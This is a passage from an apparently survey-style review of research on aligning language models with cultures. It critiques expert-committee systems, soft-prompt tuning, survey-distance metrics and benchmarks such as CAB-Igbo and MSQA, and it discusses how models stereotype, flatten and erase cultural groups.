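$$\frac{\text{expert answers from cultures that the planner listed as relevant}}{\text{all expert answers}}$$

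If the planner lists India, Japan and Thailand, and the router picks India, Japan and Brazil, the score is two thirds. The score measures whether two parts of the same system choose the same countries to consult, so the Indian expert could get every custom wrong without lowering the score. The single model was bound to do badly because it gave one general reply that rarely belonged to any listed culture.

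The published figures also suggest that every score was either 0 or 1. Their standard deviation is 0.386, the largest possible for 100 scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.82, which occurs only if 82 of the scores are 1 and 18 are 0. The most likely explanation is that the system either called experts from the planner's list or called none.

Feng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the score and the number of expert answers. That is hard to reconcile with the averages and spreads in their results table, which allow about 0.85 at most. But the score's definition alone shows that it measures routing, not whether an answer suits anyone. They also report an average of 1.077 for the share of sensitive topics that the answers cover. A share can't exceed 1, so they must have calculated something other than what they define.

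They acknowledge that the system is slow, that the experts' descriptions never change, and that 20 national profiles leave out variation within each culture. They also warn that using one model for every part may introduce bias, and that frequent topics can inflate the sensitivity measures. They suggest consulting real experts from the cultures concerned to study how the agents behave, which would be the first human check on the system.

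### Soft prompts

According to the paper's abstract, the experts come from training *soft prompts*. When a model reads an ordinary prompt, it converts each word into a list of numbers. A soft prompt consists only of such lists, and training adjusts their numbers directly. The lists needn't correspond to real words, so people can't read them. The system puts the soft prompt in front of the user's question. The model's weights stay the same, so a developer can switch cultures by switching soft prompts.

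In the discussion, however, Feng and colleagues say that they "relied on prompt engineering" to design the agents, which normally means writing instructions in words. They report no training of soft prompts in their experiments. The experts were therefore probably one model playing different roles.

Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, trained soft prompts, each as long as ten words or word pieces. They used four fairly small models and aimed to match the Hofstede scores of four countries (Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India). Ordinary training needs a signal for each answer, but a Hofstede score can be calculated only after the model has completed the whole questionnaire. The researchers therefore used differential evolution. They started with seven candidate prompts and measured the average gap between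 the model's six scores and the country's. They then mixed and varied the candidates for up to 50 rounds, looking for a smaller gap.

The gap shrank for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and country. When Llama 3.1 8B answered for the United States, the gap fell from 21.9 points to 2.9. But the researchers measured this on the questions they had used for tuning. On the World Values Survey, which they had not used for tuning, ordinary prompts with handwritten cultural examples came closer than the tuned models in nine of the 16 cases, including all four for Saudi Arabia. Three OpenAI models judged free-form answers and mostly chose those from the tuned models, but nobody from the four countries judged them.

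### Training experts on different texts

Models in a committee are more likely to differ in knowledge if they are trained on different texts. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) trains six copies of Mistral 7B, each on a different collection of mostly American news or social media posts from the political left, centre or right. Each of these *community models* comments on the user's question, and a larger model such as ChatGPT writes the reply.

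The larger model can use the comments in three ways, which correspond to the kinds of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues defined. It can summarise all of them or choose the one that best fits a requested perspective. It can also answer once for each comment and combine the results:

$$d = \sum_i w_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the spread of the model's answers after it reads comment $i$, and $w_i$ is that community's share of the population.

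The researchers compared the results with surveys from around the world. The average distance from real national responses fell by 14.9 per cent. It fell most for the United States (25.8 per cent) and least for Nigeria (9.3 per cent), as one might expect from the training texts. Adding a community model trained on descriptions of African cultures reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by a further 6.7 per cent, while other countries' results stayed about as good. An Asian model reduced the distance for India and Japan by 5.2 per cent.

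This is good evidence that a developer can fill a gap without retraining the whole system. It is less clear why this works, because adding models may help regardless of what knowledge they contribute. When the researchers replaced the six political models with one cultural model per continent, the committee's answers moved slightly farther from world opinion. With Llama 2 13B as the larger model, the distance was 0.299 for the political models, 0.319 for the cultural ones and 0.277 for both together.

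The larger model also leaves out much of the community models' input. On average, its reply reflected only 51 per cent of their comments, and 34 per cent of the reply's sentences came from none of those comments. A community model could therefore describe a custom correctly without influencing the answer.

Unlike most of these projects, *Modular Pluralism* had people judge the final replies. Five annotators preferred the committee's replies to those of a single model told to reflect diverse values, though they agreed with one another only moderately. They were asked which reply reflected a wider range of values, so the result doesn't show whether members of any community would recognise their own view in the committee's replies.

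### Five continents and one merged model

In *Cultural Palette*, Yuan, Di and colleagues (2024) used one expert per continent. They had GPT-4o answer 7,805 questions from PRISM once for each of five continents. GPT-4o then criticised its answers using Hofstede's dimensions and revised them up to three times. They trained each expert to prefer the answers for its own continent to those for the other four.

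A "meta agent" blends some of the five experts' weights, in proportions that depend on the country named in the prompt. It reads a draft from every expert, reinterprets the drafts for that country, and gives a final answer. In one example, the question was whether New Zealanders consider freedom or equality more important. The American and Oceanian experts chose freedom, the African and Asian ones chose equality, and the European one chose "don't know". The meta agent chose freedom, as did 67 per cent of New Zealanders in the survey.

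The answer was right, but some of the reasoning was strange. The African expert argued for equality because many African cultures value the community, which has no obvious bearing on what New Zealanders think. Continents are also very broad categories. A single expert covers both Bolivia and the United States, and the researchers count Russia as part of Asia.

On survey questions from 18 countries, Cultural Palette, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 75.9 out of 100 for similarity to people's answers. Llama alone scored 63.8, GPT-4o scored 71.9, and the researchers' version of Modular Pluralism scored 73.8. A model can score well on this measure by spreading its answers fairly evenly, even if it doesn't predict which answers are popular. For example, Yuan and colleagues found that Modular Pluralism's answers had almost no correlation with the survey results (−0.04), compared with 0.56 for Cultural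 Palette, although the two systems' similarity scores were close.

People reviewed the training data for ethical problems, but nobody from the 18 countries judged the replies.

### Experts as parts of one model

*CALM* puts the committee inside a single model, Qwen3 32B. Its 12 experts are small groups of layers, none of which represents a country. Four deal with how much speakers leave unsaid, four with how they manage politeness and social distance, and four with how their values affect what they find offensive. Each expert selects the inputs that suit it best. The model later infers a culture from its answer and compares it with the culture it inferred from the input. If the two differ too much, it revises the answer once.

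CALM had an F1 score of 89.1 when judging whether statements about customs were true, compared with 93.1 for GPT-4. It was more accurate than GPT-4 at recognising hate speech as defined by raters from five English-speaking countries (83.7 against 78.2 per cent), but it had been trained for this task, which probably gave it an advantage.

The researchers also tested the system with parts removed. The score on customs fell from 89.1 to 83.5 without separate experts, and to 82.9 when the experts were kept but all put in one pool. Having more experts therefore seems to help only when they are divided among the three aspects.

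The researchers don't report having people rate the model's answers. They warn that the model has no lived experience and shouldn't act as an adviser or decision-maker in sensitive situations. They also acknowledge that fixed dimensions can oversimplify cultures, for example by treating a whole society as "collectivist".

### Debate between different models

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) builds its committee from models that different organisations trained. The researchers chose seven fairly small models, including some that specialise in Korean, Chinese or Southeast Asian languages, and tested all 21 pairs. The models don't play members of a culture. The researchers hoped that differences in training would be enough to give them different knowledge.

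Each pair of models reads a short story set in one of 75 countries, along with the relevant norm from the Cultural Atlas. Each model decides whether a character's behaviour follows the norm, breaks it or does neither. The models then comment on each other's decisions and decide again. If they still disagree, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, reads the debate and makes the final decision.

The small models averaged about 67 per cent when they answered alone and 76.3 per cent after debate and judging. The share of stories on which both models were right rose from 29.5 to 63.7 per cent during the debate, so the judge wasn't responsible for the whole gain. But the judge, a larger model, scored 79.2 per cent alone, and only two of the 21 pairs did better. A developer who can run the larger model would usually do better to ask it directly.

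The experiment shows that different models make different mistakes. If a pair were marked correct whenever either model gave the right answer, the average pair would have scored 81.9 per cent, and the best pair, the Korean-English model EXAONE and the multilingual Aya, would have scored 91.6 per cent. But it is hard to know which of the two models to believe, and debate brought this pair to only 77.5 per cent.

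The written norm helped more than the debate. Without it, the small models averaged about 49 per cent. Adding the norm, a sentence or two from the Cultural Atlas, raised the average by 18 points, and debate and judging added roughly nine more. The Cultural Atlas draws on interviews with community members, so people supplied the most useful part of the system, but they did not judge the debates. The test allowed only three possible answers, so it doesn't measure whether debate would improve advice in free conversation.

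| System | Who answers | Source of the cultural knowledge | People's part in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | One model in up to five roles at a time | The model and its role descriptions | None |
| *Modular Pluralism* | Community models and a larger model | News, social media and descriptions of customs | Compared replies for range of values |
| Yuan and colleagues | Five continental models and a blend of them | GPT-4o's answers | Earlier survey answers |
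| *CALM* | Twelve parts of one model | Texts with language or regional labels | Labels for some of the test material |
| Ki and colleagues | Two different models, with a third as judge | Each model's training and a written norm | Interviews behind the norms |

### When one model supplies every voice

Five people who are each right 70 per cent of the time can reach a correct majority 84 per cent of the time only because they answer independently. Five copies of one model that always make the same mistakes are right 70 per cent of the time, however many of them vote. In between, suppose the five experts all repeat the base model's own answer on four fifths of the questions and answer independently on the rest. Their majority would be right about 73 per cent of the time:

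$$0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.84 \approx 0.73$$

Agreement among such experts is therefore weak evidence. Cultural consensus theory would make matters worse by rating the five copies as highly competent.

Disagreement among the simulated experts isn't much better as evidence. Telling a model to answer as a Vietnamese or an American person encourages it to produce a contrast, whether or not Vietnamese and American people differ on the question. The contrast can look like diversity, but each expert gives only one view for a whole country, and models tend to overstate how much members of a culture agree.

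This objection applies most strongly to Feng and colleagues' system, in which Granite 3.3 plays every expert and writes the final reply. Cultural Palette's experts have different weights, but GPT-4o wrote all their training answers, so a mistake it makes about Kenya could easily carry over to the African expert. The community models in *Modular Pluralism* learn from texts by different people. The models in Ki and colleagues' debates are more independent still, though they too were probably trained on much of the same web text.

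The extra time and computation that committees need are easier to establish. In three examples that Feng and colleagues describe in detail, choosing the experts took 22 to 48 seconds, longer than any other step. The system rated one user's question, about how far to trust television, only 2 out of 10 for sensitivity, but it still consulted five experts and took 32 seconds, compared with 11 for a single model. A debate between two models requires six responses before the judge is involved. *Modular Pluralism* argues that several small models add little to the computation a very large one already needs, which is reasonable for a large company but less so for a community organisation that runs its own small model.

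Modularity can still partly justify using separate experts, because a developer can correct the Tamil expert without disturbing the Kenyan one. A community could also control its own expert. For example, a federation of Tamil organisations could supply the expert's material and withdraw the expert if a company misused it. The model would then only have to find and express knowledge that people had supplied.

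Such a federation would need to check the final reply as well as its own expert's answer, since a composer can drop or distort the expert's contribution. It should also compare the committee with a single model that has the same Tamil material in its prompt. If Tamil readers can't tell their replies apart, the single model is better because it is faster and costs less to run.

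## Testing whether a model reflects a culture

A single prompted model and a committee can both write fluent replies, so a developer needs to test whether either one suits its future users. "Suits" can mean four different things, and each needs a different kind of test.

| What is in question | Suitable method | Example | What the method misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Closed questions with one right answer | Which harvest festival do Tamil families celebrate in January? | Whether the model mentions the custom when it matters |
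| Manners in a situation | Open answers marked by community members | A guest hands the host a wrapped present. What should the host do? | Situations that nobody thought to include |
| Values | Survey questions that a population has already answered | How important is family in your life? | How the model behaves in conversation |
| Respectful handling | Marked open answers and observation of use | A user wants a comic version of a prayer | Offence that users never report |

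Researchers often test manners with closed questions too, because these are easier to mark. In the test by Arif and colleagues, the closed version gives the model two responses to each situation, one that follows the documented norm and one that breaks it. A model that guesses is right about half the time, and no model has to write a tactful reply of its own.

Observing use means reading real conversations, with the users' permission, to see where the model goes wrong. This is the most direct way to learn how often a failure occurs in practice, but it raises privacy problems, and users may not notice bad advice.

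### Measuring the distance from a country

Survey tests compare a model's answers with a country's average answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) first convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 1:

$$x = \frac{\text{rating} - \text{lowest rating}}{\text{highest rating} - \text{lowest rating}}$$

If $m_i$ is the model's converted answer to question $i$ and $c_i$ is the country's, the distance between them is

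$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - c_i)^2}$$

Suppose a survey has three questions with options from 1 to 4. The country's averages are 1.6, 2.5 and 3.1, or 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model chooses 2, 2 and 4, or 0.33, 0.33 and 1, so the distance is 0.37. If it chose 3 instead of 4 on the last question, the distance would be 0.22, about 40 per cent less. A single answer matters less in a longer survey, but a change of format can shift many answers at once.

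Khan and colleagues measured such shifts with 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They put the questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, listing the options in ascending or descending order and asking for either an option's number or its full text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on the converted scale, so reversing a list could change an answer by more than countries typically differ. The researchers didn't reword the questions, and paraphrasing might have added more variation.

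In a second experiment, the researchers inferred the models' values from their choices. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated their preference between them. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on preferences between long-term and short-term styles (0.77 on the researchers' measure) and almost none on power distance (0.015).

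The choice of answer options can create a finding. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal values when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among 11 countries. The ranking clearly depended on forcing a choice, though the model may still have a preference, since its training may have taught it to avoid such judgements.

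Even when told to answer as people from a particular country, the models gave answers that were, on average, 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. Optimised prompts with examples reduced this ratio to 1.94. Part of the remaining gap may be unavoidable, because the researchers compared one set of answers with national averages, and a real citizen's answers would also differ from the average.

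These five models are old, and newer ones may be more consistent, but a claim of improvement still needs evidence from several formats. Suppose training brings a model 0.05 closer to a country in one format and 0.02 closer in another, but moves it 0.04 farther away in a third. The average gain is 0.01, yet a researcher who had tried just the first format would have reported a success. Using the same format before and after training only partly solves this problem, because training on survey questions can change how a model responds to the format itself. CultureSPA's gain over prompting is less than two points, so it needs to be checked in several formats.

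### Differences between societies

A model's answers can also be a short distance from a country's values without the model knowing much about that country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of nearly every dimension. A country with values near the middle then looks well represented, even if the model barely distinguishes it from other countries.

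It helps to measure the size and the pattern of the differences separately. Suppose people in three societies rate a behaviour −1, 0 and 1, and three models estimate those ratings.

| Model | Estimates | Average error | Size of differences | Correlation with the real pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4, 0, 0.4 | 0.40 | 40% of the real size | 1 |
| B | 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | None | Undefined |
| C | 1, −1, 0 | 1.33 | The real size | −0.5 |

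Model A gets the order right but understates the differences. Model B gives the same answer for every culture, but its average error is half that of model C, so a test that reported only average error would score model B as better at reflecting culture.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) makes this separation. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies, most of them students, had rated 15 behaviours in each of 10 situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then estimated the average ratings. The differences between societies in the models' estimates were only 43 to 49 per cent as large as the real ones, and the average correlation with the real pattern was between 0.23 and 0.33. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. The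 researchers suggest this is because people write more openly about behaviour they consider vulgar.

Prompting in the local language helped modestly. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries' answers when prompted in either English or Arabic.

The study also found that when the prompt named no society, each model's ratings came closest, or second closest, to its own estimates for the United States. Americans' real ratings were a weaker match, ranking between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies. Some of what looks like an American default in these answers is therefore the models' inaccurate picture of American culture.

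### CAB-Igbo

Unlike these tests, CAB-Igbo, from October 2026, requires a model to explain customs. It covers the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria whose language has roughly 30 million speakers. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues explain in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* that a native speaker and an Igbo linguist designed the questions without using text from the web. Native speakers from two states, Imo and Ebonyi, checked every question, and the team revised or removed any on which these speakers disagreed. The researchers contrast their test with BLEnD, an earlier test of everyday knowledge, which includes a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in northern Nigeria, where Thanksgiving isn't a local custom.

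The 296 questions cover food (73), religion and festivals (67), family life (58), proverbs and other oral tradition (38), etiquette (35) and funerals (25). One question is about what a family understands when a kola nut breaks into five parts. Each question is written in English and Igbo, and in two formats. The multiple-choice version has three wrong options, each based on a particular misunderstanding, such as a Western assumption or a Yoruba custom. In the open version, the model explains its answer in two to four sentences.

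The test was run on eight models. An Igbo linguist then marked 1,415 open answers to 59 of the questions, giving each answer 0 to 2 points on four criteria. The table shows the scores for two of these criteria, averaged over English and Igbo prompts.

| Model | Multiple choice, English | Multiple choice, Igbo | Cultural accuracy (0–2) | Language quality (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2% | 98.1% | 0.53 | 1.99 |
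| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 91.1% | 0.06 | 2.00 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4% | 86.6% | 0.07 | 1.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 46.1% | 0.06 | 1.93 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 99.5% | 74.4% | 0.10 | 1.74 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.0% | 28.7% | 0.04 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 51.5% | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B Lite | 96.8% | 64.8% | 0.01 | 0.69 |

On the 59 questions about Igbo culture, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87 per cent of the time, but only 2.3 per cent of its explanations were fully correct, even though its sentences were faultless. Gemini chose the right option 97.2 per cent of the time, and 26 per cent of its explanations were fully correct.

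Most models' cultural accuracy was just as low in English, so switching to Igbo isn't the main cause. Gemini's rose from 0.24 in English to 0.78 when both the instruction and the question were in Igbo. As with taarof, a model's answers in English may not show everything it has learned about a culture.

The multiple-choice scores are suspiciously high. Even the small Llama models chose the right option more than 96 per cent of the time in English, though they could explain almost nothing. Some wrong options may be too easy to dismiss. For a proverb about sharing first within the extended family, one wrong option is equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism", an unlikely message for a proverb. Testing models on the options without the question would show how much such clues help.

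The open-answer marks also need caution, because only one person gave them. The marks for cultural accuracy and for richness were identical for every answer. Uzor and colleagues argue that a wrong answer can't be culturally rich, which is reasonable but doesn't explain why no answer was accurate but not rich. For all eight models, the average mark for the fourth criterion, how well an answer fits the situation, is within 0.02 points of the midpoint between accuracy and language quality. The four criteria therefore seem to provide only two separate pieces of information. The gap between fluency and knowledge is probably real, but a second marker might find it smaller. The team plans to have two people mark 100 to 200 answers.

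Technical failures can also look like a lack of knowledge. GPT-OSS 20B left 60.5 per cent of its multiple-choice answers blank because its reasoning used up the permitted length. With the questions in their original order, 97 per cent of the answers it did give were correct.

### Names and wording that look like culture

A story full of local names can seem to reflect a culture even if little else in it does. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 89,253 sentence completions, stories and news reports about 18 occupations, written by 12 models in English, French and Chinese. Software picked out cultural details such as apple pie, croissants and "Grandma Li" from the stories and reports, but only 3,926 of these texts, or 6.6 per cent, contained any.

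The researchers then trained a classifier to guess which of the three languages each detail came from.

| Version of the detail | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 99.1% |
| English translation | 72.1% |
| English translation with names masked | 55.8% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% |

About two thirds of the classifier's advantage over guessing disappeared when the original wording and the names were removed. The rest may reflect stereotypes rather than cultural understanding, since a model that puts a croissant in every French story would also be easy to recognise. But masking names can also remove real content, because a name like the Latin Quarter may matter to a story set in Paris.

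A model rated how relevant each detail was to the cultural contexts of the three languages. On average, it gave the highest score to the context the detail came from, but its ratings differed from people's by about two points on a seven-point scale. The outputs would have looked better without this comparison with people's ratings.

Removing cues is harder in some languages. When Feng, Liu and colleagues deleted names and gendered words from the texts, a classifier became much worse at identifying the main character's gender in English and Chinese. Its accuracy hardly changed in French, because French grammar still revealed the gender. A comparison across languages can therefore reflect differences in grammar rather than in culture.

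### Frameworks for a broader test

*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into three abilities. *Cultural sensing* is recognising that a request depends on culture, *cultural scoping* is working out whose culture is relevant, and *cultural fluency* is giving an accurate, varied and suitable answer.

If a user asks whether it is polite to leave food on the plate, the model should recognise that the answer depends on culture and that the user hasn't named a place. It could ask where the dinner is, or explain that leftovers can signal abundance in China and waste or dislike in Japan. The Indonesian host who didn't mention Indonesia got bad advice because the model didn't recognise that the answer depended on where the host was. More facts about Indonesia wouldn't have fixed this scoping failure.

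The Google team recommends two kinds of prompt. Diagnostic prompts test a specific piece of knowledge. Naturalistic prompts create a situation that calls for tact without mentioning politeness, which makes the test closer to real use. People from varied backgrounds should judge whether the replies are appropriate. The researchers warn that a single score can't capture all these abilities, and suggest combining results according to the purpose, for example as the number of errors to expect in a given number of requests.

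The framework is a plan for measurement and contains no model scores. CAB-Igbo's criteria include all three parts of cultural fluency, and its marks suggest that these parts are hard to tell apart in practice. Some of the framework's ideal answers are debatable. Under the framework, a model asked how to disagree with a boss should recommend direct debate to a Dutch user and an indirect approach to a Japanese one. Many Dutch and Japanese employees might find this advice too simple.

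*ScopeBench* (2026) addresses a related gap in earlier cultural tests. According to its comparison, none of them labels whether a norm should apply to everyone or only to members of its culture. A model could therefore pass such a test and still impose one community's dietary rule on every user.

*AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) uses UNESCO's categories for cultural statistics to organise 1,500 English prompts. The categories make gaps easy to see. For example, two festival categories contain 771 of the prompts, while opera and musical instruments have one each. But the categories don't show which topics matter most to a community.

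*AlignCultura* also counts four kinds of failure: stereotyping, treating a varied culture as uniform, saying too little out of caution, and applying a norm in the wrong context. Qwen3 8B made at least one of these errors in 54.9 per cent of its answers, compared with 36.4 per cent for CulturePark, a model with cultural training. But models sorted the prompts, wrote and filtered the reference answers, and judged the results, with no community members involved. One recommended reply, on whether to serve alcohol at family gatherings, says that practices vary and that hosts should consider everyone's preferences. This is inoffensive but doesn't help a host who already knows the guests.

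### The objection that culture is not trivia

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman make a more basic criticism in *Culture is Not Trivia*. They looked at the limitations acknowledged in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. Forty per cent of the papers mentioned covering too few cultures, 28 per cent missing the variation within a group, and 12 per cent using data that stayed fixed while culture changed. The researchers argue that these problems come from the lack of a theory of culture, so larger datasets won't solve them.

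Their main argument is that facts collected from what people write about cultures are mostly beliefs about those cultures. A model that learns from such text learns the writers' stereotypes and misses whatever people do without remarking on it. For example, saying "pop" for a fizzy drink can mark an American as a Midwesterner, but the statement "Midwesterners say pop" is a belief about Midwesterners that circulates in the United States. The meaning of a habit also depends on the occasion. In one study, Asian American pupils used a "foreign" way of speaking both to accommodate their immigrant parents and to mock classmates.

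The objection is strongest against tests built from websites and country profiles. It applies less to CAB-Igbo, which draws on its authors' own community, though it too leaves out questions with several defensible answers. Some facts, such as the local emergency number, matter even if they reveal little about culture as a process. A high score on facts is a problem only when someone presents it as proof of cultural understanding.

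Zhou and colleagues recommend *localisation*, which means adapting a particular product to a stated audience. The developers of a health chatbot, for example, might find that differences in medical knowledge matter more than nationality. Localisation makes testing much easier, because the developer can list the situations that users will face. It helps less with a general chatbot, whose users might ask about anything.

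### Scores of recent models

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on cultural facts in July 2026. Native speakers wrote the 1,064 questions from local sources in 11 languages. Each question has one short answer that doesn't change over time.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No definite answer | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 29.6% | 2.6% | 69.6% |
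| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 43.2% | 1.7% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.4% | 48.0% | 1.6% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 34.1% | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 64.5% |

Which model is best depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most correct answers, but Claude Opus 4.7 gave the fewest wrong ones in this table because it often declined to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the test. It only had to check whether each reply contained the known answer, which limits any bias towards its own replies, but an independent judge would be safer.

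Chen and colleagues deliberately included obscure facts, so these scores don't show how often a model is wrong about everyday matters. The results on manners from Eriksson and colleagues are similarly recent. But a recent paper may still test older models. CAB-Igbo appeared in October 2026 but mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025, and *AlignCultura*'s failure rates come from small or older models. Those two tests show weaknesses worth looking for in a current model, but not how common they are.

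### Checking a claim of cultural alignment

Someone who reads that a model is "aligned with Indonesian culture" can check the claim in this order:

1. Find out which Indonesians the claim covers, and whether it concerns knowledge, manners, values or respectful handling. A score on one is weak evidence about the others.
2. Look for the source of the right answers. Community members, an old survey, a country profile and another model are very different authorities. The routing score for committees of simulated experts used no outside source at all.
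3. Compare the result with a cheap alternative, such as the untrained model with a good prompt, or one fixed answer for every country.
4. Repeat the test with the options reversed, with and without a neutral option, and in open conversation. The improvement should be larger than the variation between formats.
5. Ask about neighbouring countries too. If the model gives Malaysians and Indonesians the same answers, check whether the two populations really agree.
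6. Leave "Indonesia" out of some prompts, as real users do, and see whether the model asks where they are.
7. Translate some replies and mask the names, then see what cultural content remains.
8. Have at least two Indonesians mark open answers separately, without knowing which model wrote them. Read the answers on which they disagree, and those that the model left blank.
9. Check which version of the model the researchers tested and how they chose the questions. IndQA, for example, kept only questions that most of OpenAI's own models had failed. If the product now runs on a newer model, repeat the test.

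## Stereotyping and flattening of cultures

A model can score well on a test about Indonesia and still write as if all Indonesians were alike. Cultural alignment can make this worse, because it trains the model to make more claims about what "Indonesians" do.

### Stereotyping, flattening and erasure

Stereotyping means attributing a fixed trait to people because of the group they belong to. A model does this if it assumes that a user who mentions being Japanese would never contradict their boss. Cultural knowledge becomes a stereotype when the model assumes it applies to a particular person. "Many Indonesian hosts open presents later" describes a custom, but telling a user "You're Indonesian, so you'll open it later" assumes that they follow it.

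Stereotypes can be flattering and still cause harm. *SeeGULL* (Jha, Davani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Asians are hardworking", which seems harmless until someone uses it to rank Asians against other people, and which exists alongside the belief that Asians are socially awkward. For this reason, *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) analyses favourable and unfavourable gender stereotypes separately.

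Flattening means presenting a group as more uniform than it is. When Wang and colleagues asked models what life is like for a non-binary person in the United States, the models often described how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored. Many non-binary people face this, but not all of them use "they", and one human participant used both "he" and "they".

Erasure means leaving a group out or reducing it to a caricature. Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, asked for travel advice with prompts such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" Eight of the world's 22 sub-regions, including Western Africa, never appeared in 280 answers.

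Not every omission is erasure, since any short answer leaves out most of the world. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, require anyone who alleges erasure to specify six things. For the travel advice, they might be:

- the target (West African cities)
- where the erasure occurs (the recommendations)
- the knowledge the answers should draw on (cities worldwide)
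- the social pattern that the answers repeat (Western media's neglect of African culture)
- a better alternative (suggesting Dakar to some music lovers)
- how the answers play down the target (by never naming it)

The better alternative is the hardest part to specify. A developer has to define a fair selection before measuring how far a model falls short of it, and few people would expect a fair selection to include every region equally often.

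### Matching the majority and losing everyone else

Suppose 55 per cent of a country's people approve of couples living together before marriage and 45 per cent disapprove. A model that always answers "approve" for that country gives the most common answer, but its users would not learn from it that nearly half the country disapproves.

Some scoring methods reward this behaviour. If a researcher compares each answer with that of a randomly chosen person, the model that always says "approve" matches 55 per cent of the time. A second model, which says "approve" in 55 of 100 conversations and "disapprove" in the other 45, reproduces the country's opinions perfectly. Yet the share of its answers that match is only

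$$0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.505$$

Unless a model knows more about each person, training it to maximise exact matches teaches it to ignore the minority.

Wang and colleagues collected 100 replies to each question from people of each identity, and 100 from each of four models playing that identity. People's replies were more varied on nearly every measure. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were especially uniform, and their 100 replies typically covered only three of five possible positions. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, didn't solve the problem. At 1.4, GPT-4 produced gibberish and was still less varied than people on three of the four measures.

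Wang and colleagues attribute the models' lack of variety to the basic training objective, which rewards likely text. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model does best on this objective when its probabilities match the proportions in its training data. If 45 per cent of the relevant text expressed disapproval, the model would ideally give disapproval a probability of 45 per cent. Later training on human preferences may contribute more, and the researchers suspect it did for the GPT models. But the one model whose developers had removed moralising answers from its training data also gave less varied answers than people did.

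### How cultural alignment can cause flattening

Stereotyping and flattening often begin when developers infer a person's values from their country, although most variation in values lies within countries. A developer who knows only that a user lives in India does not know the user's region, faith or age.

Panels of experts can hide disagreement. Suppose 60 per cent of a community follows one funeral custom and 40 per cent follows another. A developer asks five randomly chosen members and accepts an answer if at least four agree, the rule that Madhusudan and colleagues used in India. The panel will accept the majority's custom about a third of the time and the minority's 9 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the developer will drop the question. If a model is trained only on accepted answers, its training data won't show that people differ, whatever the panel decides.

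Dropping contested items removed the red band for deafblind users from the guide cane rubric, even though the practice seems fair because it favours neither side. Tests that revise or remove contested questions, as CAB-Igbo did, can't penalise a model for ignoring disagreement.

Averaging has a similar effect when the developer keeps only the result. CultureRL goes further by penalising answers that contradict the majority's view.

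Experts may also describe an ideal version of their culture. Someone explaining a traditional wedding might list every ceremony, including those their own family skipped.

Finally, naming a group in a prompt can produce a caricature. When Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 to speak as a Black woman, some of its replies began "Hey girl!" or "Oh, honey", while its replies as a White man began "Hey buddy". Naming a culture doesn't reliably make answers more accurate either, since some prompts moved models farther from French opinion.

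This exaggeration is compatible with the finding by Eriksson and colleagues that models understate the differences between societies' norms by more than half. A model can overdo a group's vocabulary and still underestimate how far the group's opinions differ from other people's.

*Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how training shapes models, notes that evaluation alone doesn't show where such failures arise. A developer could find out by asking a model the same questions before and after each stage of training. If the variety in its answers disappears after preference training, for example, adding more cultural data at an earlier stage may not restore it.

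### Ten models compared with ten countries

Pothugunta and Lalor used cultural consensus theory to look for flattening. They had ten models answer 146 World Values Survey questions, on 12 subjects, as a person from each of ten countries would. Each model answered with six versions of the prompt, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. They then compared these with real people's answers.

Their first measure is the share of questions on which the models' consensus answer matches the human one. They estimated each group's consensus answer to each question and rounded it to the nearest option.

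The second measure compares the strength of the consensus. In consensus analysis, the first factor explains more of the variation when respondents agree more strongly. If $VE$ is the share it explains, the difference is

$$\Delta_{VE} = VE_{\text{models}} - VE_{\text{people}}$$

A positive result means that the models agree with one another more than people do.

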